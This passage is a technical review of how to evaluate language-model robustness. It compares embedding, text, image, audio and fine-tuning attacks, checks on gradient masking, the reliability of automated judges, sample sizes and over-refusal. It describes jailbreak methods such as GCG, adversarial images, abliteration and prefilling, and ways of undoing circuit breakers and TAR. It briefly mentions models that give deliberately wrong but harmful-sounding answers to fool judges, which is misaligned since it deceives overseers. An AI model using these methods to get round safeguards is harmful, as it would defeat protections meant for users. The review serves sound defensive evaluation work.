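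For some kinds of harm, such as insults, it seems to matter less whether the attacker or the model wrote the text, because a dictated insult is still an insult. But an attacker who dictates an insult could have typed it directly, while one who has removed the refusal can have the model write a thousand new ones.

The attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models by Zaremba and colleagues include both kinds of control. When the target was always 42, the soft tokens could carry the whole answer. They couldn't when the target was the correct answer plus one and the attack was tested on problems it had not been optimised for, because the correct answer differed from problem to problem. The model had to solve each problem itself to give the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

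Removing a refusal doesn't prove that the model has dangerous knowledge either. A model without that knowledge may agree to help and then invent a procedure that doesn't work. Chen and colleagues think that part of an answer might be enough to get the rest out of a model, which would be dangerous if an attacker half remembers something that a developer has tried to remove. This works only if the model adds the missing part correctly.

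## How continuous attacks compare with text, image and fine-tuning attacks

Few people who want to misuse a model would start by optimising its input vectors. Most can only give it text, images or audio, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead. How useful a continuous attack is as a test therefore depends partly on how well its results predict what these other attacks would achieve.

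### Text attacks

The most direct comparison is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, where Che, Casper and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models. They made 64 of these from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology and saving eight versions from each training run. Other researchers had released the remaining model.

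Five of the attacks used text: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a perplexity-guided search called BEAST, and a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, changed the model's internals. One optimised changes to the embeddings, one optimised changes to the activations at layer 5, one removed 15 per cent of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model in different ways.

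The embedding attack was much more limited than an unconstrained one. Che and colleagues capped the perturbation's ℓ2 norm and applied it to the sentence that introduces the questions. The same perturbation had to work for every question. They made all their attacks universal in this way so that a success would reflect the model's own knowledge rather than answers the optimisation had written into the prompt.

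The table gives percentage accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology knowledge for the original model and four of the eight methods. Guessing gives 25 per cent. RMU pushes the model's activations on dangerous text in a random direction, ELM trains the model to imitate a model without that knowledge, and TAR trains it to resist fine-tuning.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
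|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Against circuit breaking, the best text attack raised accuracy by only two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. An auditor who used only text attacks would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. For six of the eight methods, fine-tuning for one gradient step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. A single step on harmless text is very unlikely to have taught the models dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

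On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a text attack that it had kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. In this experiment, fine-tuning gave a fairly reliable upper estimate of what text attacks could do.

Che and colleagues make a weaker claim for the embedding attack. Its success tended to rise and fall with that of the five text attacks, but they don't present it as an upper estimate. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were still clear.

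They also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 that differed in how they handle harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on every version except one that had been trained to comply with everything. But it did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary text attack that takes several turns of conversation. Nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between tampering and the five text attacks.

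### What a correlation can show

The success rates of two attacks can be correlated across models without one being a bound on the other. Suppose a continuous attack succeeds on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of requests to three models, and the best text attack succeeds on 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The rates are perfectly correlated, but the continuous attack understates the success rate of the best text attack by 30 percentage points for each model.

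If a stronger continuous attack succeeds on every request to all three models, the result is an upper bound for text attacks but can't rank the models. Unconstrained attacks often do succeed on every request. The correlations that Che and colleagues found for their capped attack therefore don't apply to an attack that always succeeds.

Their 65 models also include versions saved at different points in the same unlearning run, so they aren't independent. A version saved early still has most of its knowledge, so no attack can raise its accuracy much, whereas a later version has more for an attack to recover. This would make the results of different attacks rise together even if the attacks exploited different weaknesses. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the models that had unlearned best, which should reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. They also warn against treating their p-values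 as formal tests.

As a stricter check, Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict results for models trained with an unlearning method that was left out of the fit, holding out one method at a time. They predicted the success of the best text attack from the results of four other attacks. Adding tampering attacks to the pool from which the four were chosen raised their measure of fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Part of this gain may be luck, because they report the best set of four from each pool and the larger pool contains many more sets. Tampering results did not help predict the average text attack. Text attacks predicted each other better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97.

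A correlation can also break down once developers optimise for the test. Phi-3-mini, for example, was no more resistant to PAIR after continuous adversarial training. All 65 models in the comparison came from one 8-billion-weight model, so the relationship may differ for other base models.

### Images

Images and sound are continuous inputs that an ordinary user can send to a deployed system. A typical chatbot that reads images passes the picture x through a vision encoder E, a network that turns it into a set of vectors. A projection P then converts these into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings:

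e_image = P( E(x) ), with x ∈ [0,1]^d

The language model receives the image as a sequence of soft tokens, e_image, alongside the text embeddings. An attacker with all the weights can backpropagate from the target response to the pixels.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, attacked image-reading chatbots through their images. They started from random pixels and took up to 500 gradient steps, with no effective limit on the change, to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tried. The changes were small, with an average ℓ2 size between 0.86 for LLaVA and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

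Text attacks did far worse. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two of the four models, are built on Vicuna. When Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna with up to 30 optimised text tokens, the better of two methods succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

Carlini and colleagues built a set of tasks with known solutions to find out whether Vicuna was robust or the text attacks were weak. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely token, then tested whether the text attacks could find such prompts. The better attack solved 11.1 per cent of the tasks, and 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. They therefore conjectured that better text attacks would also break chat models, and GCG did so later that year. In this case, the success of continuous attacks predicted future text attacks better than the failure of existing text attacks did.

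### Why an image attack is narrower

An attack on free embeddings can use any vector, while an image attack can use only vectors that the encoder and projection produce from some image. Because pixel values are bounded and the encoder and projection are continuous, these vectors are bounded too.

An attacker who uses images also has fewer numbers to choose than one who sets the vectors directly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the encoder turns it into 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the language model receives 1,048,576 values. Images can then reach only a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible vectors.

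Even so, an embedding test isn't always stronger than an image test. An attack with twenty soft tokens fully controls twenty positions, while an attack through the image in this example partly controls 256. To cover every possible image, an embedding attack must be able to change all the vectors the image would occupy, in the same places in the prompt.

### Stronger and weaker results with images

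Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breaking on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that reads images. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about 12.5 per cent of its range, and over 1,000 steps it tried to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They checked the answers to 133 harmful requests by hand. With circuit breaking, the model complied with 84 per cent fewer requests, and its scores on two tests of ordinary image tasks stayed within 0.5 per cent of the original model's.

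The 84 per cent is a relative reduction, so 100 successful attacks would fall to 16. The test also has the same weakness as the original embedding test, because the attack optimised only the opening. Schwinn and Geisler's re-test covered the two text models but not this one, so we don't know how much a better search would raise the success rate.

On models without such a defence, the same image can work as an attack with many different requests. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimised a single synthetic image to make a model begin its answer with an agreeing phrase, whatever the request. The image succeeded more often than the universal text prompts they compared it with, on up to 93 per cent of requests in the SafeBench set for the most vulnerable models.

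An attacker who wants to use such an image against a closed chatbot has to make it on an open model and hope that it transfers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested over 40 models and found transfer very hard to achieve. It partly worked between models that started from the same weights and differed only in some later training. Rahmatullaev and colleagues did get an image to work on unfamiliar models by optimising it on several others at once.

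Optimised images may transfer poorly between models partly because the attacker has too much freedom. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these images overfit the model they were made on. They transferred better when the researchers restricted the image and aimed for a meaning instead of an exact wording. Loosening the limits on an attack can therefore make it stronger against the model it was made on but less effective against others.

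An attacker may not need access to the language model. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) used only the vision encoder to optimise innocent-looking images so that their encoded vectors matched those of harmful content. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also computes gradients only through the encoder, which reduces the computation needed. A company that keeps its language model secret but uses a public encoder could be open to this kind of attack.

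### Audio

Sound reaches the language model in much the same way. In *GRM* (2026), the attacker adds a change δ to the spectrogram S, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and the model receives f_enc(S + δ) from its audio encoder. Optimising δ only to break the refusal can make the model misunderstand the request and give an irrelevant answer, so the method changes only selected frequency bands. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) requires the result to be valid audio, and *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) lets the attacker change only the recording, not the text prompt.

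Optimised noise isn't always the most effective attack on audio systems. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) used an ordinary text-to-speech model and changed the wording and spoken delivery of harmful requests. On OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, an older voice model, this attack had a 96.33 per cent success rate on JailbreakBench, compared with 87 per cent for an earlier audio attack. A test that looks only for worst-case changes to the sound wave could miss this easier attack.

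### Fine-tuning

Anyone who can insert vectors into a downloaded model can usually retrain it too. They can even turn a continuous attack into a change of weights by replacing the embeddings of a few unused tokens with the attack's vectors. Typing those tokens then has the same effect as inserting the vectors. A model that withstood every change to its weights would therefore withstand every attack on its embeddings, but no known safeguard comes close to that. Some people can fine-tune a model but can't insert vectors, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service that never exposes its embeddings.

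For most attackers, fine-tuning is more convenient than a continuous attack. An attacker only has to fine-tune a model once, and can then share it and use it with normal chat software. An individual continuous attack has to be run again for each request. At the five seconds per request that Beyer and colleagues measured, 1,000 requests would take about 83 minutes.

This probably explains much of the difference in computation that Hossain and colleagues found, where a run of the embedding attack needed about seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack. In 2024, a universal attack compared well with fine-tuning because it used the same vectors for every request. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes, and no fine-tuning run took more than 50 steps. A training step processes several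 examples at once, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computation required.

Fine-tuning also did more harm than the embedding attack in tests by Hossain and colleagues. The strongest attack trains the model on harmful answers that open with an educational disclaimer, and its StrongREJECT score averaged 0.84 over 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. However, the comparison favours fine-tuning, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of each fine-tuning attack on each model but only one setting of the embedding attack.

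The main drawback of fine-tuning is that it can damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most harmful answers regardless of side effects, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model this damaged may be of little help to a criminal even if it agrees to every request, so they limited the loss of accuracy in their main results. A continuous attack leaves the weights intact, so any damage lasts only as long as the attacked vectors are in the prompt.

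### Defences against both kinds of attack

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to make open-weight models resist fine-tuning. At every training step, it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then adjusts the weights to make this attack less effective.

TAR is the safeguard that came closest to withstanding both kinds of attack. In tests by Che and colleagues, neither fine-tuning nor the capped embedding attack raised its accuracy on dangerous biology above 36 per cent. But the TAR model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench and often struggled to write fluently. A model this impaired will resist most attacks, so the result is weak evidence that TAR protects a useful model.

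Hossain and colleagues found something similar with the version of TAR that its developers released for refusing harmful requests. It lowered the worst score after tampering by 0.12, but the model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended Llama 3. Some of its answers failed only because they were in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24 per cent under more lenient marking.

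Measured resistance to fine-tuning also depends heavily on the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, another defence, against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was still at least 0.82 for every defence they tuned this way.

Other researchers have seen the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that papers often claim that such defences withstand thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. According to Che and colleagues, a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also found these safeguards easy to undo.

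Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to simpler attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested fine-tuning defences against two methods that need no gradients. Abliteration removes the direction in the activations that the model uses for refusal, and prefilling supplies the start of a compliant answer. Both methods worked because the defences had left the harmful knowledge in the model. An embedding attack is usually designed to elicit the same kind of opening, so it would probably succeed on many of these models too.

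A defence can also reduce the success of text attacks but fail against fine-tuning. CRL extends circuit breaking, and its developers meant it to withstand attacks on text and embeddings. Hossain and colleagues found that it reduced GCG's success rate from 15 to 5 per cent. But after malicious fine-tuning, the released CRL model had an average score of 0.85, the same as the undefended Llama 3.

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain information, so the model can't reveal it. In the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering resisted attacks on the activations as well as circuit breaking did and, unlike circuit breaking, didn't fail quickly under harmless fine-tuning. An attacker can still supply the missing information through the prompt, fine-tuning or soft tokens. Filtering also doesn't prevent insults or threats, which any fluent model can write.

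### What each result can stand in for

If anyone can download a model, a successful continuous attack on it is direct evidence of a real weakness, but a failed one isn't evidence that the model is safe. Fine-tuning is usually easier and has undone defences built to stop attacks on the input. A claim that the weights are safe to release should therefore be tested with fine-tuning, even if embedding attacks fail.

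For a chatbot that accepts only text, a successful continuous attack is an early warning. It shows that refusal depends on the input staying among ordinary tokens, but not that a working text prompt exists. In 2023, working text attacks followed such a warning within months. A capped attack is more useful than an unconstrained one for comparing similar models. Fine-tuning gives the better estimate of the worst that single-turn text attacks can do, though Cascade suggests that this estimate may be too low for long conversations.

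If the chatbot accepts images or sound, its developer can attack those inputs directly by computing gradients back to the pixels or the recording. Free embeddings are then mainly useful as a test that is harder for the model to pass. If a thorough search over vectors in the positions a picture could occupy finds no successful attack, an image attack is unlikely to succeed either. If the search does find one, the developer still has to check whether any picture can produce those vectors.

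## Checking the attack and scoring the answers

Testers can't judge a model's robustness from an attack until they have checked that a failed attack was working properly or that a successful one produced harmful answers. Researchers who tested image classifiers learned to check their attacks after years of announcing defences that soon failed. Most of their checks also work for language models, but scoring a written answer is much harder than scoring an image label.

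### Why an unlimited attack on images should always succeed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that an attack on an image classifier should always succeed when there is no limit on the distortion, so a success rate below 100 per cent means that the attack needs improving. An attacker who can change the pixels freely can replace a picture of a cat with a real picture of a dog.

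Even a fairly modest limit on how far an attacker can change the input can allow attacks that no classifier can withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if an attacker can change every pixel by half its range, they can turn any picture into the same plain grey one, so no classifier can do better than guess.

The rule has exposed at least one false claim. The developers of the AI-Guardian defence reported that attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time even when each pixel could change by twice its full range. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) treats that impossible figure as a sign of a faulty attack. The paper's attack changed each pixel by at most a quarter of its range and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

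If an attack is certain to succeed, its success rate gives no information about the model. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an unlimited attack had to move the input.

### Gradient masking and its signs

An attack often falls short of full success because of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

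- It can include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding.
- It can add randomness, so that a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- It can pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen defences. One of these defences deliberately makes the gradient less useful to an attacker by keeping the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, the values (3.0, 2.9) become (3.0, 0), but if the second value rises to 3.1, they become (0, 3.1). A tiny change in the input can therefore make the output jump, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it.

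Attackers can often work around such a step. If a language model's software replaced every input vector with the embedding of the nearest token, the gradient through that step would be zero almost everywhere. The attacker could keep the step when running the model but compute the gradient as if it weren't there. Athalye and colleagues used this trick on image defences. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

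They also list five signs of gradient masking:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- An unlimited attack falls short of 100 per cent.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs that the gradient search missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs are useful warnings, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because some defences mask gradients without showing these signs. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a worthless defence could pass every item on their own much longer checklist.

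Some results on language models resemble these signs of gradient masking. On Llama 3.1, random noise succeeded on more requests than optimised vectors did, and on Vicuna, attacking twenty vectors worked less well than attacking five. But neither result proves that the models mask gradients, because an attack with good gradients can also fail if it optimises the wrong objective.

### Whether the rule holds for language models

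An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label the attacker wanted, such as "dog", has the highest probability. An embedding attack only makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the model can still go on to give a safe answer.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a better loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the optimiser is perfect. Suppose an attacker has two candidate vectors:

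- Vector A gives the opening a probability of 0.99, and the model then continues with a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time.
- Vector B gives the opening a probability of 0.70, and the model then continues with a harmful answer 80 per cent of the time.

The loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.01 for A and −ln 0.70 = 0.36 for B, so minimising it favours A. But the chance of the opening followed by a harmful answer is about 10 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B.

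The rule therefore holds for the target response but not for the harmful answer. With enough free vectors and enough steps, the loss on a short opening should come close to zero. No theorem guarantees this for a trained chat model, but the experiments support it. Schwinn and colleagues got the opening every time in 2023. In the unlimited test of CAT and CAPO, the loss went to zero on every adversarially trained model. If the loss stays high, the problem is probably in the search.

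A low rate of harmful answers may mean that the search is weak, the target is unsuitable, or the model recovers after agreeing to help. If a tester used a complete harmful answer as the target, a low rate would point to a weak search, but the attack, rather than the model, might then supply the answer.

Text attacks provide a partial substitute for the rule. If a typed prompt gets a harmful answer to some request, then that prompt's embeddings get it too. So if an embedding attack can set the whole prompt and still fails on that request, it has failed to find vectors that are known to exist.

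### Checking the search step by step

A tester can go through the checks in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. The tester plots the loss at each step for a few requests. Carlini and colleagues expect it to fall at nearly every step, and suggest a smaller step size if it doesn't. A loss that stays high can also come from a mistake in the target. Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token that is invisible in the finished text. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests with and without this token in the target. After 250 steps, the success rates were 91 and 63 per cent. An embedding attack with the same mistake would have to overcome the same obstacle.

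2. The tester tries several step sizes and optimisers. Athalye and colleagues thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than taking many steps. For language models it may matter more, since a new optimiser and starting point together accounted for much of the change in the circuit breaker re-test. Tramèr and colleagues add that methods without gradients sometimes work better on a loss that is hard to differentiate.

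3. The tester restarts the search from different points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well for images. If the tester keeps the restart with the lowest loss, the model still gets only one scored answer. If the tester keeps whichever restart the judge calls harmful, each restart counts as another try.

4. The tester doubles the number of steps and checks that the success rate stays the same. Image attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million. With language models, the success rate can fall as the attack overfits its target, so the tester should also save vectors from earlier steps.

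5. The tester chooses a target that suits the model. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured the loss on an answer beginning "Sure, here's". It varied widely between models and was extremely high for versions trained with circuit breakers, CAT or latent adversarial training. These models avoid the phrase even when they have no reason to refuse, so an attack that aims at it will make them look more robust than they are. A better target copies the way the model normally begins a helpful answer.

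6. The tester adapts the objective to the defence. If a monitor reads the activations, for example, the attack has to get past the monitor as well as produce the opening. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had nearly all faced attacks that their developers called adaptive, but many of these were copies of attacks on earlier defences. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this step.

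The loss curve and the answers together help to locate the fault:

| Loss on the target | Answers | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Refusals | Gradients, step size, starting point, target tokens |
| Falls close to zero | Refusals or nonsense after the opening | Target and objective |
| Falls close to zero | Harmful according to the judge but not to a person | Scoring |

After these checks, the tester can compare the results with those of random search. For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per example. That many would take a lot of computation with a language model, which has to write an answer for each one, but 20 were enough to show that the gradient attack on Llama 3.1 was weak.

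The comparison should be made request by request, because averages can hide how many requests are vulnerable to at least one attack. If each of four attacks breaks a different quarter of the requests, the best single attack has a success rate of 25 per cent, even though the four together break every request. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends combining the attacks on each example before taking the average.

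Ordinary software settings also affect the result. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups, the attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, depending on the chat template, the filter for impossible tokens and the numerical precision of the weights. Without the system prompt, it was 47 per cent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly criticises earlier benchmarks for making it hard to separate differences between models from differences in how people tested them.

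### One try or many

Beyer and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting success. In a single-try test, the attacker finishes the optimisation and the judge scores one answer. In a many-try test, as with the cumulative rate, the attack succeeds if any answer from the whole search is harmful. The many-try test suits an attack on a downloaded model, but a chat service may notice someone sending hundreds of similar prompts, so the single-try rate can matter more there.

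If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tries is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^k

This is the share of requests that the test would mark as broken on a model that never gave a harmful answer:

| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
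| 5% | 5% | 64% | Nearly 100% |

If the attack really breaks a share s of the requests, the test reports s + (1 − s)F, where F is the share of unbroken requests wrongly counted as broken. With s = 30 per cent, a false-positive rate f of 1 per cent per try, and 20 tries per request, it reports about 43 per cent.

Real errors are not independent, because a judge that mistakes one harmless answer for a harmful one will probably make the same mistake with similar answers to the same request. The errors then fall on fewer requests, so for a given average f, the formula tends to overstate their effect.

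The test result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Most tests use greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most likely token and so gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually sample, so the model sometimes picks less likely tokens. Suppose a model refuses a request in 90 per cent of its sampled answers and complies in the rest. Its greedy answer may well be a refusal, which would score as zero successes. But the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 samples is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

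Conversely, an attack can work on the greedy answer but on few of the sampled ones. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic conditions and judging each one separately and in full. A test that stops after 100 tokens could miss a refusal that comes after the model has agreed to help.

### How far judges disagree

Most studies use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change which model or attack looks best. Beyer and colleagues collected 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under ten attacks and scored them with two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as they expected from its stricter definition. The gap also varied, with biases of up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and up to 24 per cent across models, which can change how attacks and models rank.

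Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the study can't show which judge was right. The attacks it describes work on text or supply the start of the answer, so the judges' biases may differ for embedding attacks. They could well be larger, because attacked embeddings can produce stranger answers than the judge saw in training.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labellers, who rated 6,642 answers from four open-weight models on a scale from refusal to full compliance. On a balanced selection, four judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

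The labellers saw only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out the many obvious refusals, so judges don't necessarily get half of all answers wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are refusals that the judge recognises, and it gets half of the other 100 wrong, it is right 95 per cent of the time. But a many-try test depends on the flagged answers, so low accuracy on them still matters.

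The judge's precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. The paper corrects a success rate by multiplying it by this share, so a rate of 80 per cent with a precision of one half becomes 40 per cent. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

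The paper's figure for overall precision is unclear. It gives 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but the percentages beside them are the wrong way round for those counts. If the counts are right, only 22 per cent of the flagged answers were harmful. In the hand check of the circuit breaker re-test, 19 of 20 flagged answers were harmful. Testers evidently have to measure precision again for each combination of judge, attack and model.

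Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language model judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. The copies were equally safe, but most judges tended to prefer the one with the apology, by a net margin of up to 98 per cent. When the judges compared answers from different models, which is closer to normal use, adding apologies shifted the results by at most 15 points. An attacked model that apologises and then complies could therefore get a better safety score than it should.

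To catch such problems, Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. This would reveal a badly biased judge, but it isn't enough when each request gets many tries. Even if the judge labelled 100 harmless answers correctly, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, it would wrongly mark 52 per cent of safe requests as broken after 20 tries. A safer method is to have a person read the flagged answers and count a request as broken only after finding one that is actually harmful.

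### How many requests a test needs

A test on a limited set of requests also has sampling error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the best estimate of its success rate is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. This interval accounts only for chance in which requests are in the set. Judge errors and random variation in the answers add further uncertainty.

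A result of zero has an interval too. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no success in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5 per cent:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8 per cent

The experiments with CAT and CAPO used 40 requests, so their scores of zero are compatible with a true success rate of up to nearly 9 per cent. A tester would need about 370 requests without a success to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent. Extra answers to the same 40 requests wouldn't help much, because they provide no information about other requests.

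Small differences between defences are equally uncertain. On Gemma, GCG succeeded on two of 40 requests against CAT (interval 0.6 to 17 per cent) and seven of 40 against CAPO (7 to 33 per cent). The intervals overlap, so the results are weak evidence that CAT is better.

Judge bias can make the difference between two models look more certain than it is. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared the reasoning model o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues read the scores off a chart and estimated that, according to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5 per cent of the attacks and Claude 78.9 per cent (p = 0.004). When people scored the answers, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues say the paper's overall conclusion still stands because it also rests on larger internal tests.

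### Coherent, correct and useful answers

People can also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose that under attack, a model complies with the request in 90 of 100 answers. Seventy of those answers stay coherent to the end, 20 are also factually correct, and five contain information that a web search would not turn up. The success rate could be 90, 70, 20 or 5 per cent, depending on the definition.

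An answer can score high on compliance but low on coherence, like the repeated phrases that Schwinn and colleagues saw, or high on coherence but low on correctness, like a fluent procedure that doesn't work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted even faulty procedures as harmful, because they rated the model's willingness to comply and not its accuracy. The paper also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some models give deliberately wrong answers that sound harmful and fool automated judges.

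The right score depends on the type of harm. An insult only has to be coherent to do harm, while instructions for a chemical procedure are dangerous only if they are correct and hard to find elsewhere. Checking this takes an expert, and many testers don't have one. If the attack is universal, they can at least put the same vectors into prompts with ordinary exam questions and measure the model's accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the model's harmful answers are probably unreliable too.

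### Reporting over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. A tester should report it alongside robustness because a defence can easily improve one while worsening the other, as MixAT did.

The requests in an over-refusal test should sound dangerous but be clearly harmless, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues contrast this with a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Some developers would want their model to refuse the email request, so a refusal isn't clearly a mistake.

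With XSTest's 250 requests, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way when the model answers half of them. A newer set, CoCoNot, has 1,306 similar requests and would reduce the margin to less than 3 points. Using the larger set is practical because each request needs only one answer and no attack.

### The case for smaller tests

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own recommendations. GCG takes 256,000 forward passes per request, so many university groups would be unable to meet a rule requiring thousands of requests. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly, and a large effect shows up even in a small sample. Language is ambiguous, so a perfectly objective judge may be impossible, and automated judges are the only practical way to score millions of answers. Image generation has advanced rapidly even though researchers have criticised its standard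 measures for years.

They propose a compromise in which each benchmark includes a small fixed set for development, and researchers use the full set for their main claims.

The argument based on computing time is much weaker for embedding attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* reports five seconds per request, so ten restarts on each of 500 requests would take about seven hours on one processor. In tests that allow many tries, reading the flagged answers may well take longer than running the attack.

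A small sample is enough to show that a defence fails. If an attack breaks 50 of 50 requests, its true success rate is very likely above 92 per cent, which is enough to reject the defence. If the attack breaks none of the 50, the true rate could still be 7 per cent, which is far too high to claim that the model is robust.

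## Matching the test to the claim

Even a well-run attack can't settle whether a model is robust until its developer has said what the word means. It could stand for any of four claims:

- Nobody who holds the weights can get the harmful behaviour.
- Getting the behaviour costs an attacker more than it did before.
- The model lacks the knowledge that the behaviour requires.
- People who can only type text can't get the behaviour.

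A model can meet one of these and fail the others. For example, a chatbot might refuse every typed request for a recipe that is still stored in its weights, while anyone with those weights could extract the recipe in seconds.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Result that would refute it | What an unconstrained continuous attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holder of the weights can get the behaviour | The strongest attacks of every kind, including fine-tuning | One genuine success | A success is decisive, and a failure gives only a lower bound on the weakness |
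| The behaviour costs more than before | The same attacks with and without the defence, at many budgets | An attack that works as cheaply with the defence as without it | The final success rate is beside the point, but the cost of each success matters |
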